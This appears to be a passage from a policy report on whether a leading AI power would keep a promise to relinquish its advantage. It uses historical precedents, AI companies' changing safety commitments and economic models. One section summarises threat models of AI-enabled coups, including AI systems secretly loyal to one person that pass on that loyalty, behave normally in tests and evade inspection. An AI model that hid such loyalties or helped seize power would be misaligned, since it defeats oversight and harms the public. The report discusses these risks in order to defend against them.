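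Caesar's supporters had some reason to hope that he would eventually resign, as Sulla had. Early in 44 BC he took the title *dictator perpetuo*, usually translated as "dictator for life". Wilson points out that the Latin may have meant only that he would continue without interruption for as long as he saw fit, which would have left him free to step down. Like a rival of a leading AI power, Caesar's opponents had to choose between waiting to see whether he would give up power and attacking him first. A group of senators killed him within two months of his taking the title, but this did not save the Republic.

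Mark Antony, Caesar's former deputy, then had the dictatorship abolished and made accepting it punishable by death. In 22 BC the Romans offered it to Augustus anyway. He refused because he already had other ways to rule the empire. A leading AI power could likewise close the agency that ran its emergency programme but keep the models elsewhere in the government.

### Coup leaders who promise elections

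Many modern coup leaders have also promised to give up power. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo describes the "promissory coup", in which the plotters claim to be defending democracy and promise to hold elections and restore it as soon as possible. These made up about 35% of successful coups before 1990 and about 85% afterwards. Because so many plotters make this promise, it is very weak evidence of what any one of them intends.

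Some coup leaders did hold elections. *Coups and Democracy* (Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans, 2014) found that the great majority of successful coups during the Cold War led to lasting rule by the new leaders. After 1991, most led to competitive elections within five years.

Marinov and Goemans attribute the change in 1991 to international pressure, which seems more likely than army officers becoming more honest. Western governments were less worried about losing an ally to Moscow, so they could threaten to withdraw aid, and the countries that depended most on that aid were the first to hold elections after a coup. This is encouraging evidence for penalties, since even people who had just taken power by force responded to them, but the threats worked because those people still needed something from abroad.

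Holding an election is also weaker evidence than it seems that a leader has kept a promise to give up power. Bermeo is more pessimistic than Marinov and Goemans, finding that few promissory coups led quickly to competitive elections and that even fewer produced a better democracy. They disagree partly about what counts as keeping the promise, since a leader can meet its literal terms by holding a vote within five years but stay in power by arranging to win.

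Recent events in West Africa fit the more pessimistic view. After the coup in Mali in August 2020, the new authorities agreed to an 18-month transition. In July 2025, an appointed legislature gave the country's military ruler, Assimi Goïta, a five-year term that could be renewed without an election. By then Mali's government had broken with France and turned to Russia for military help, so the Western threat to withdraw support had lost much of its force. In Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya took power in 2021, and a transitional charter barred him from running for president. A new constitution removed the bar, and he won the presidential election in December 2025. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they are what we would expect from Marinov and Goemans' explanation when outside pressure weakens.

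### Presidents at the end of their terms

Presidents who reach a term limit have usually sworn to uphold the constitution that contains it. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and colleagues surveyed presidents around the world who had reached their limits since 2000 and found that about a third tried to stay in office.

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. They most often tried to amend it. Others persuaded a court to reinterpret the term limit, claimed that a new constitution had restarted the count of their terms, postponed the election, or put a loyal substitute in office. About a third of the attempts failed, usually because of broad popular resistance, and courts rarely stopped a president on their own.

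If presidents are any guide, a leading AI power probably would not announce that it was breaking its promise. It could say that the danger had changed, that the old agreement did not cover a new kind of system, or that the handover needed another two years. Each of these claims might be true, which would make it harder for other countries to agree on when to respond. The promise would need clear terms and someone outside the leading power's control to interpret them.

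Leaders' willingness to give up power also seems to depend on what will happen to them afterwards. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), Daniel Krcmaric studied whether leaders in trouble went into exile. Before the late 1990s, those responsible for mass atrocities were about as likely to go into exile as other leaders. After international prosecution became a serious possibility, they were about six times less likely to. Exile was no longer safe for them, so some had a stronger reason to fight on.

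Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), argue that dictators who have concentrated power in their own hands are more likely to cling to it, because they are more likely to face exile, prison or death once they lose it. Military officers who rule as a group can often return to their barracks and keep their careers. The evidence is correlational, and brutal rulers may cling to power for other reasons too, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, threatening to punish the people who run a leading power may discourage abuse beforehand, but it also gives those who have already abused their position a reason never to give it up.

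### South Africa's bombs

South Africa gave up something closer to a strategic advantage, its nuclear weapons. It had secretly built six and was working on a seventh when F.W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered their destruction, and by mid-1991 his government had dismantled them, destroyed most of the design documents and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He did not tell parliament about the weapons or their destruction until March 1993.

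In that speech, de Klerk said South Africa had wanted a limited deterrent because it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa and could not rely on outside help. By 1989 most of that fear had gone. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. Apartheid had isolated the country, and the bombs had become an obstacle to ending that isolation. So its leaders could see that the original danger had passed, and disarming brought them benefits that keeping the weapons would have put at risk.

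De Klerk's government may have had another motive for disarming. It was preparing to negotiate an end to white minority rule, and some observers suspect that it didn't want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bomb. If so, the type shift problem favoured disarmament, because leaders who distrust their likely successors have a reason to destroy a dangerous capability while they still can. An American administration that expected to lose the next election might want to give up a decisive lead in AI for the same reason, though it could equally decide to use the lead before leaving office.

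South Africa had never admitted to having nuclear weapons, so it had not promised anyone in advance that it would disarm. Its case shows that a state can give up a powerful capability, but not that another country could have known beforehand that it would. Even afterwards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had to work through years of production records to check that South Africa had declared all its weapons-grade uranium. They found no sign that any was missing. Uranium can be weighed, and replacing a hidden stockpile takes years of work at a large plant, whereas anyone with access to model weights can copy them quickly.

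South Africa also kept the uranium from its six bombs, under international safeguards, and it still had scientists who knew how to use it. It could have built new weapons faster than a country starting from nothing, though inspectors would probably have noticed. Even with the bombs, it could never have dominated the major powers.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

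The Charter left the details to later agreements, but suggested that the clause might typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). OpenAI would have to estimate that chance and decide whether its competitor cared enough about safety to deserve the help.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what guides the company, which does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes any further. That leaves room for a joint pause, but falls short of agreeing to help a competitor win. He also writes that OpenAI has become a much larger force in the world and must be ready to change its positions.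 He promises to be open about when and why its principles change, but does not explain why he left this one out.

Desmarais takes the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. OpenAI may behave that way, but its new principles don't withdraw the Charter or even mention it. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to become a more conventional company, lists the clause as surviving the restructuring with the rest of the Charter. So the promise probably still formally stands, but it is much less clear whether anyone could make OpenAI keep it, because the wording leaves so much to the company's own judgement.

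OpenAI would also give up far more by keeping the promise now than it would have in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit research organisation. Desmarais reported that by April 2026 its valuation was on a par with Anthropic's, which was $800 billion. If OpenAI stopped competing now, it would have to explain this to investors and employees who weren't there when it made the promise. This is the power shift problem on a small scale, and it appeared long before OpenAI had anything close to a decisive advantage.

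The clause was also less demanding than the promise a leading power would have to make. It would apply only when somebody else was about to win, so OpenAI would be giving up only its chance of coming first. The clause did not cover what OpenAI would do if it came first.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards the company would need before its systems could become more dangerous. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In 2024, the company still described this promise as "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate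 safeguards".

The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, because the overall danger depends on what every leading developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

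In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds three practical reasons. First, it had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but the tests often gave ambiguous results. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, which concluded that the highest level of security was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

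These reasons are serious, because a pause by one company could easily do more harm than good if its competitors overtook it. But competition was already intense in 2023, and it was the most obvious reason the promise might one day become hard to keep. A commitment to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

Anthropic removed the most demanding part of its promise before it had to act on it. The company says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and the others rush ahead, "has not yet arisen". Until then, it had kept the less demanding parts. In May 2025, it introduced its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, and it reports that it could do so alone at a reasonable cost. Even so, it adjusted the rules slightly that month, excluding sophisticated insiders from the list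 of attackers its security had to withstand, on the grounds that the dangers in question did not call for protection against them.

Changing a commitment openly has some merit. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. A president who wanted a third term might have done just that, keeping a rule's wording and changing its meaning. Anthropic instead told everyone that the commitment had changed, so outsiders could respond. A rival state would want the same openness from a leading power, if it came early enough to act on.

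People disagreed about how binding the promise had been. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times.

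The phrase comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. It works because the sailors have wax in their ears and orders to ignore him if he asks to be released. Anthropic had no one in the sailors' position, because everyone with a role in changing its policy is part of its own system of governance. Under the 2026 policy, the chief executive and another senior official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after the company's public mission. Anthropic had published eight versions of the policy by May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Some revisions made it stricter, including one that gave the trust a say over who reviews the company's risk reports, but each of them depended on Anthropic's consent.

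An appendix still contains a smaller promise, which is closer to the subject of this report than the one Anthropic dropped. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that could automate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

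This is easier to believe than the old pledge, because a company that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. It also deals with the danger while the leader still has time to spare. But Anthropic would use up some of its lead for safety, and could speed up again as soon as a competitor got close. It does not promise to help anyone catch up, or to let others check its power once the danger is over. An April 2026 update made clear that Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but that is not a promise to pause.

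### Where these comparisons break down

People gave up power most readily when they had little to gain from keeping it, could leave safely, and still had to deal with others who could cause them trouble. A leading AI power might have much to gain from keeping its advantage and face few others who could cause it trouble. The Roman dictator depended on citizen soldiers, the coup leader on foreign aid, and the president on officials who would carry out his orders. A company depends on its staff, its investors and its host government. AI systems that could fight, administer and do research would reduce a leader's need for all of this support.

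For the same reason, the figures above can't be turned into a probability that a leading AI power would keep its promise. About a third of presidents tried to outstay their terms, but all of them were constrained by constitutions and by voters and armies that might turn against them. If those constraints explain why the other two-thirds left, a much larger share might try to stay without them. On the other hand, presidents who want another term are usually ambitious and enjoy the job, while a government might be more willing to give up power if it found that dominating the rest of the world was expensive, dangerous and unpopular at home.

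Sulla is the best example of a ruler who gave up power without being forced to. But he first killed many of the people he most feared, then handed Rome back to Romans of his own class and retired to private life. A country can't retire, so it would have to coexist with the states it had given up the power to control, and some of them might remember what it had done while it had that power.

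## Why might a leader keep the promise when nobody can force it?

A leader that could dominate everyone else might still decide that domination wasn't worth it. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry looked at what the strongest states did after winning major wars, when they were most free to do as they liked. He argues that such a state often gains by accepting limits on its power, which he calls strategic restraint. It joins institutions that give weaker states a say in its decisions and make its behaviour easier to predict. In return, those states follow it willingly, so it doesn't have to threaten them every time it wants something.

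His main example is the United States after 1945. It had by far the world's largest economy and, until 1949, the only nuclear weapons. It helped build institutions such as NATO, in which smaller allies could argue with it and sometimes change its policy. Western European governments feared that the United States might dominate them, but also that it might withdraw and leave them to face the Soviet Union alone. An alliance that tied the Americans to Europe eased both fears. The Soviet Union relied much more on force. It sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep its allies in line. In 1989 it stopped threatening to intervene, and its allies' communist governments fell within months.

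The American case is better evidence for restraint than for giving up an advantage, because the United States kept its army, its nuclear weapons and its leadership of the alliance. It was also less restrained towards countries it needed less, and in the 1950s it helped to overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala. And it had a powerful enemy, which made willing allies especially valuable. The alliance did outlive the Soviet Union, as Ikenberry can point out, but even in the 1990s the United States was not strong enough to do without allies altogether.

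Ikenberry also gives the leading state a selfish reason to bind itself early. It expects to grow weaker one day, and the rules it sets up while strong may protect it then. A leader that was sure its advantage was permanent would not have this reason, but it could hardly be sure. If it saw even a one-in-five chance that another country would catch up, it would have to consider how that country might treat it.

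### If AI makes coercion cheap

Having willing followers saves a leading power money only because controlling unwilling ones is expensive. An occupying power needs soldiers, police, informers and officials, and its voters may turn against the occupation if soldiers die. AI could do much of this work with few casualties. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots would have to become much more capable to replace soldiers, but if they did, occupation could become very cheap.

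Suppose a leader can extract 100 a year from a country it has subdued, but must spend 80 to hold it down. Domination then nets 20, less than the 50 that willing trade would bring in. If AI cuts the cost of occupation to 20, domination nets 80 and the leader has a reason to switch. But AI will probably make trade more valuable too, and if trade then brings in 90, restraint is the better choice again.

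So Ikenberry's argument can hold even when coercion is easy, if the gains from cooperation grow fast enough. Nobody knows whether they would. Free people tend to share their best ideas more readily than conquered people do, but a leader whose AI systems produced better ideas might not care. Patell and Guest think that a dominant United States would lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could outgrow and out-innovate its rivals, but they doubt that this loss alone would make its promise credible.

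The leader might also need others for longer than the idea of a sudden breakthrough suggests. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects advanced AI to arrive in many small steps and to help some fields much sooner than others. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would take time to build. In his view, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on everybody. If he is right, a leader with superb cyberweapons might still depend on foreign factories, and would have a reason to treat their owners well. Forethought, however, warns that once AI can do AI research, it could speed up its own development so much that many dangerous capabilities appear at around the same time. Mazarr's argument seems stronger for manufacturing than for hacking or propaganda, which need little besides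 computers.

### A stake in other people's prosperity

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason for restraint that doesn't require the leader to want willing followers. In a 1993 article, he compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and drives the others away can rob the same people every year, so he wants them to have something worth taking next year. He takes a regular share as tax. He may also keep order and build roads, because he will collect part of whatever people gain. Olson called this stake in their gains an encompassing interest. One of his examples was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, who taxed people heavily but defeated a notorious roving bandit.

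Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this argument to a superintelligence that cares nothing for people, wants what they own, and is too strong for them to punish or escape. In each period it can trade with them, tax them or steal everything. It never trades, because it would have to pay. Stealing brings in the most at first, but afterwards people have little reason to produce anything it could take. It will therefore prefer taxing to stealing if

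δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what it gets by taking everything the first time, s is the smaller amount it can take in each later period, and T is what it gets each period by taxing. The discount factor, δ, measures patience on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.9, a gain next period is worth 90% as much as the same gain now.

Suppose stealing would yield 100 in the first year and 10 a year after that, while taxing would yield 40 every year. The superintelligence will tax if its discount factor δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects it to be more patient than that, because backups could keep it running indefinitely.

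A human ruler has less time. Suppose he has a δ of 0.95 but a 40% chance of losing power each year, and cares only about what he can get while in office. His effective δ is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so he steals. Most presidents also care about their party, their country and their place in history, which makes them more patient. Still, while term limits stop a president from entrenching himself, they also shorten the time in which he personally gains from other countries' prosperity. Thompson makes a similar point about AI. Some researchers want to build systems that care only about the short term, hoping they will be less likely to seek power, but a powerful system of this kind would have more reason to steal.

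The leader's choice also depends on what it wants to take. Tax revenue depends on people continuing to produce, whereas land and minerals are there whether or not anybody works. Suppose AI does most of the world's work, so taxing foreigners brings in only 10 a year. Seizing their territory is still worth 100, but leaves nothing to take later. The leader now needs a δ of at least 0.9 to hold back.

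Thompson argues that even a superintelligence would value human work, because any computing power it used for routine jobs would be unavailable for something more important. It would gain by leaving those jobs to people, for the same reason that rich countries buy things they could make themselves. But this principle, called comparative advantage, doesn't ensure that the work pays enough to live on, or that it is worth more to the leader than the land the workers occupy.

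Even where Olson's argument works, it gives the leader a reason to protect people but not their governments. A conquered province that pays a moderate tax is better off than a looted one, but it has lost the independence that a promise of restraint is supposed to protect. The argument also gives the leader no reason to step down, since its stake in other people's prosperity comes from its monopoly on taking from them. Thompson accepts that his reasoning would apply to slavery. A patient superintelligence that enslaved people might give them healthcare and education if this made them more productive.

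A less complete advantage would leave other countries with better options. In another version of Thompson's model, people can move to territory run by a rival superintelligence, so each superintelligence takes less from them to keep them from leaving. Skilled workers and investors could likewise move to a rival if the leading country were one of several strong ones. People who can't leave may still be able to refuse to produce. A superintelligence can't seize goods that don't exist yet, so it might have to pay for them in advance. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. An army could seize its factory, but would struggle to build next year's machines without its engineers and suppliers. This gives the Netherlands some protection until AI can replace those engineers and suppliers.

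Thompson adds that a dominant ruler may choose to limit itself, perhaps by capping taxes, because people invest more when they expect to keep some of the proceeds. Breaking the limit would cost the ruler future income, but that loss is a deterrent only as long as the ruler needs the investment.

### Would great wealth make generosity easy?

A very wealthy leader might keep its promise because it doesn't want anything badly enough to take it. If AI made its economy ten times larger, 1% of its output would be worth as much as 10% of today's. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, so a gift of a given size becomes easier to make as the giver's wealth grows. The cost of feeding and treating the world's poorest people would not grow nearly as fast as such an economy, so at some point even a mildly kind government could pay for it without much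 sacrifice.

The history of foreign aid gives this idea some support. Rich countries gave about 0.5% of their national income in official aid in the early 1960s and about 0.3% in 2024. The share fell, but these countries had grown so much richer that they gave far more in total. If a country kept giving 0.3% while its economy grew tenfold, its aid would also grow tenfold.

But a rival mainly wants the ability to resist, and getting richer doesn't make that easier for the leader to give. Once others can resist the leader, they may also be able to threaten it, and with AI they might build more dangerous weapons than they have now. Status is also hard to share, because only one country can be the strongest. Governments also quarrel over values. Amodei's coalition of democracies would try to outlast governments that depend on repression. An American administration that found such repression intolerable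 would still object to it after becoming rich, and would find it easier to intervene.

Wealth could still remove some causes of conflict. A country with abundant energy and materials has less reason to fight over oil, and one with excellent defences may worry less about its neighbours. But a country that needs nothing from others also has little reason to be careful with them. Thompson notes that a self-sufficient superintelligence might not bother to steal, but could still harm people as a side effect of what it was doing. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, though they would need to have something it wanted.

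### The price of a broken promise

Political scientists use the term audience cost for the support at home and trust abroad that a leader loses by breaking a public promise. The prospect of this loss could help restrain a leader whose advantage was still incomplete, even if it would matter little to one whose advantage was decisive.

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested how power and reputation affect trust. In March 2018, they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan controls, and assured Washington that it looked forward to peaceful relations. The researchers varied which side was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam for more.

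In one experiment, people found China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable when China was stronger. A record of restraint made the assurances more believable, while a bad record lowered trust by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. There was no clear sign that a good record helped a stronger China less than a weaker one. That is encouraging for a leading AI power, though the stronger China in the experiment's scenario had an advantage in only one region.

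People may have been reacting to China's aggression towards Vietnam rather than to its broken promise. A survey of 1,515 American adults in May 2024 tested the effect of a broken promise separately. Everyone read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, but only some learned that this went against the country's earlier commitment to peace. Learning about the commitment lowered trust in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by 0.16. It did not measurably reduce people's willingness to work with either government.

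The Americans in the survey were more forgiving of an ally than of a rival. If people elsewhere react the same way, America's allies, which have the most influence over Washington, will be the slowest to punish it for breaking a promise to Beijing. They may also keep dealing with the United States even if they distrust it, because they have to.

Libya suggests that the prospect of losing credibility can fail to restrain a powerful country. Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he sought and received American assurances that Washington would not press for his removal. In 2011, the United States joined a military intervention against his government, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably broke those assurances. North Korea's government soon cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. The intervention did damage American credibility, but the prospect of that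 damage had not stopped the United States from taking part.

A country can also build a good reputation and then lose it when its leaders change. After victories over Austria and France, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck took no territory from Austria and made treaties to reassure other powers. He took Alsace and part of Lorraine from France, but his diplomacy helped delay an alliance between France and Russia for about two decades. His successors abandoned this policy, and the alliance followed.

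If AI advances gradually, the leader will have time to build such a record. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States show restraint with each new capability. He admits that the promises alone would be weak, because the two countries trust each other so little. A record of restraint would make them somewhat more credible, though an aggressive leader could build one too.

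Voters may not punish a leader who breaks the promise. In the survey experiment in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict if the president had promised to stay out. But Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment and reported in 2023 that they had not found this effect.

The evidence is better for broken threats than for broken promises. In an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition, *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down from a threat. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans and found that people in a threatened country correctly expect this punishment. These findings may not apply to promises of restraint, because abandoning a threat makes a president look weak, while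 breaking such a promise might make a president look strong.

### Giving Congress a say

American institutions could give opponents of an attack a chance to object before it happened. Patell and Guest propose more congressional control over first strikes, meaning nuclear or non-nuclear attacks designed to stop the victim from hitting back.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who does this to report to Congress within 48 hours and generally to stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees to an extension. But presidents have found ways around it. The Obama administration claimed that the 60-day limit did not apply to its air strikes on Libya because they were not "hostilities". The Trump administration claimed that it needed no approval for its 2025 strikes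 on Iran's nuclear programme, and justified them partly as the defence of another country. A future president could make similar claims about an AI-enabled attack.

Such an attack might be over within an hour, so a 60-day limit would be useless. Patell and Guest want Congress to require consultation before a president uses force against another state, and mention proposals that would give Congress more authority over the decision. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition. That bill failed, as did similar ones in 2021 and 2023.

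A president could also attack in secret. Normally, the president must tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances", he can tell only the Gang of Eight, a small group of congressional leaders, and can extend this restriction after 180 days. He can also tell nobody in Congress beforehand if he informs the committees later "in a timely fashion", a phrase that presidents and Congress have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline, abolishing the 180-day extension, and informing more committees when a covert action might amount to using force.

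Patell and Guest also propose closer oversight of secret AI weapons programmes. At present, the defence secretary can limit information about some of these programmes to a few senior members and staff of the relevant committees. Patell and Guest would end this exemption for weapons developed with AI. They also suggest a formal policy against first strikes. A president could adopt one without Congress, but the next president could cancel it just as easily.

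With these reforms, more people would know about a planned attack, and some of them might object. But Congress might support the attack. In 2002, it authorised war against Iraq by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The reforms could also slow the leader down when it needed to act quickly against a dangerous AI system. An exception for emergencies would again raise the problem of who declares an emergency.

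### When rulers no longer need people

Congress can stop an attack only if the soldiers and officials who would carry it out obey the law. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could weaken this check and help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A president might not need to plan a coup from the start. During a military crisis, the government could rush robot soldiers into service and train them to obey both the law and the president, without deciding which takes priority. If the two later conflicted, some of the robots might follow an illegal order. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson points out that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. But under current law, he says, it might be legal to program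 robots simply to obey the commander in chief.

A company's chief executive might also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which could end up in the armed forces. They would behave normally in tests and act for him only when they had the chance. Researchers have built small-scale examples of AI systems that hide their goals in this way, but hiding a loyalty through several generations and a military inspection would be much harder.

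The third danger is that a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI systems. They could use these systems to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers while their opponents had nothing comparable. They could also use them to hide secret loyalties from inspectors, which would make the other two dangers worse.

Plotters might not need to control most of the armed forces. In the podcast, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers believe it has already won. Soldiers don't want to be on the losing side, so a small force that seizes a radio station and claims victory can sometimes win over the rest. Davidson thinks 10% of an automated army might be enough if the other 90% had instructions to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

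In the past, people could make a country hard to govern after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with it. A ruler whose AI systems could replace strikers and reluctant officials would have less reason to give in.

All this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, and the first two dangers also require governments and armies to rely on it heavily. But a decisive strategic advantage would probably require similar capabilities. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system powerful enough to give a country military dominance would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. They think a race would make this worse, because the country would have to develop the system quickly and in secret.

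A foreign government can rely on the leader's promise only as far as it can rely on the checks that hold the leader to it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that the United States would break its promise while Congress, the courts and the army can still restrain the president, and a 60% chance if someone seized power. If the rival puts the chance of a coup at 20%, the total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, and three-quarters of it comes from the possible coup. Making the lawful government more trustworthy would do little to reduce that part of the risk.

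Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Companies should check their systems for hidden loyalties, build them to refuse to help with a coup, and give several independent groups access to their most capable models. A determined president could remove some of these protections, but not those that depend on other people's consent. Leaders have a selfish reason to support these protections now, because they don't yet know who would win a struggle for power.

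This may be the most practical way to make a promise to foreigners more credible, because Americans have their own reasons to want it. It would need to happen before anyone could use AI to seize power. Someone who had already seized power that way would be especially unlikely to give up the country's advantage abroad, because foreign governments that could resist him could also help his opponents at home.

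## Can an expiry date or a trigger end the advantage?

A leading power could write the end of its advantage into law at the start, while other countries can still bargain over the terms. The usual tool is a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date or after a set event unless somebody renews it.

An expiry date could help prevent a war by limiting how long a rival is in danger. In the game Patell and Guest use, with the numbers from earlier, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of domination above 20%. Suppose it thinks a dominant leader has a 10% chance of abusing its advantage each year. The risk is 19% over two years and 27% over three, so the rival waits if the advantage expires after two years but attacks if it lasts three.

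A two-year limit would keep the peace in this example, but only if the rival expected it to hold. If there were an even chance that the leader would extend the limit to three years, the risk would be 23% and the rival would attack. It would wait only if it thought the chance of an extension was below about one in eight. So it matters how often governments renew emergency powers.

### What the clause has to settle

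A calendar date is easy to check, but nobody knows when the danger from AI will pass. If the date comes too early, the leader must either extend its advantage or give it up while dangerous systems still exist. A trigger, such as "when AI systems are safe", fits the purpose better, but someone has to decide whether it has happened.

The clause must also specify what happens if nobody acts and who can grant a renewal. Two American laws show how much this matters. Under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, a president can impose temporary tariffs for 150 days, after which they end unless Congress passes an act to extend them. President Trump used this power in February 2026. Everett (2026), in *Messy tariffs send Capitol Hill scrambling*, reported that Democratic senators promised to block any extension, which they believed would need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. Under the National Emergencies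 Act of 1976, an emergency also ends after a year by default, but the president can renew it without anyone else's agreement by publishing a notice.

Foreign governments would want their own say in any renewal rather than relying on a vote in Congress alone, because Congress might want to keep the advantage too.

The hardest thing to settle is what physically changes on the expiry date. If the legal authority for an emergency AI programme ran out, the data centres would still be running the same models, and the president would still be able to use them, though no longer legally. That legal limit would matter a lot to citizens who can enforce it in court, but very little to a foreign government that can't. To reassure a rival, an expiry clause would have to require something inspectors could see, such as closing data centres or handing over chips, or rely on systems built to stop working by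 themselves.

### How often emergency powers end

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act because old emergencies had piled up, including one from 1933 that was still in force. Emergencies have piled up again under the act. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations since 1979. By June 2026, at least 47 were still in force and 34 had ended. The status of the other ten was less clear.

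Presidents ended 32 of those 34, sometimes just by merging one emergency into another. Congress ended one, the Covid emergency, in 2023. The other, concerning Russian uranium, expired in 2013, a year after President Obama declared a replacement. A few of the unclear cases, such as the 2009 swine flu emergency, probably also lapsed because nobody renewed them. Automatic expiry seems to work when a president no longer wants the power.

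The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The original danger had gone once the hostages came home in January 1981, but officials found another use for the power. FAS quotes a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that the emergency continued mainly to give a legal basis for settling who owned the late Shah's disputed assets. Trump extended it into its 48th year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), explaining that relations had not returned to normal and that the two countries were still carrying out their 1981 agreements.

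Congress plays little part in these renewals. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026), the Iran notice entered the record with three other renewals on a day when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds. The act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty.

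Congress has also lost most of its power to end an emergency against the president's wishes. Under the original act, a majority of both houses could end one. A Supreme Court ruling in 1983 made such votes invalid, and Congress then replaced them with a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019, both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed the resolution. President Biden ended that emergency in 2021, and Trump declared a new one in 2025.

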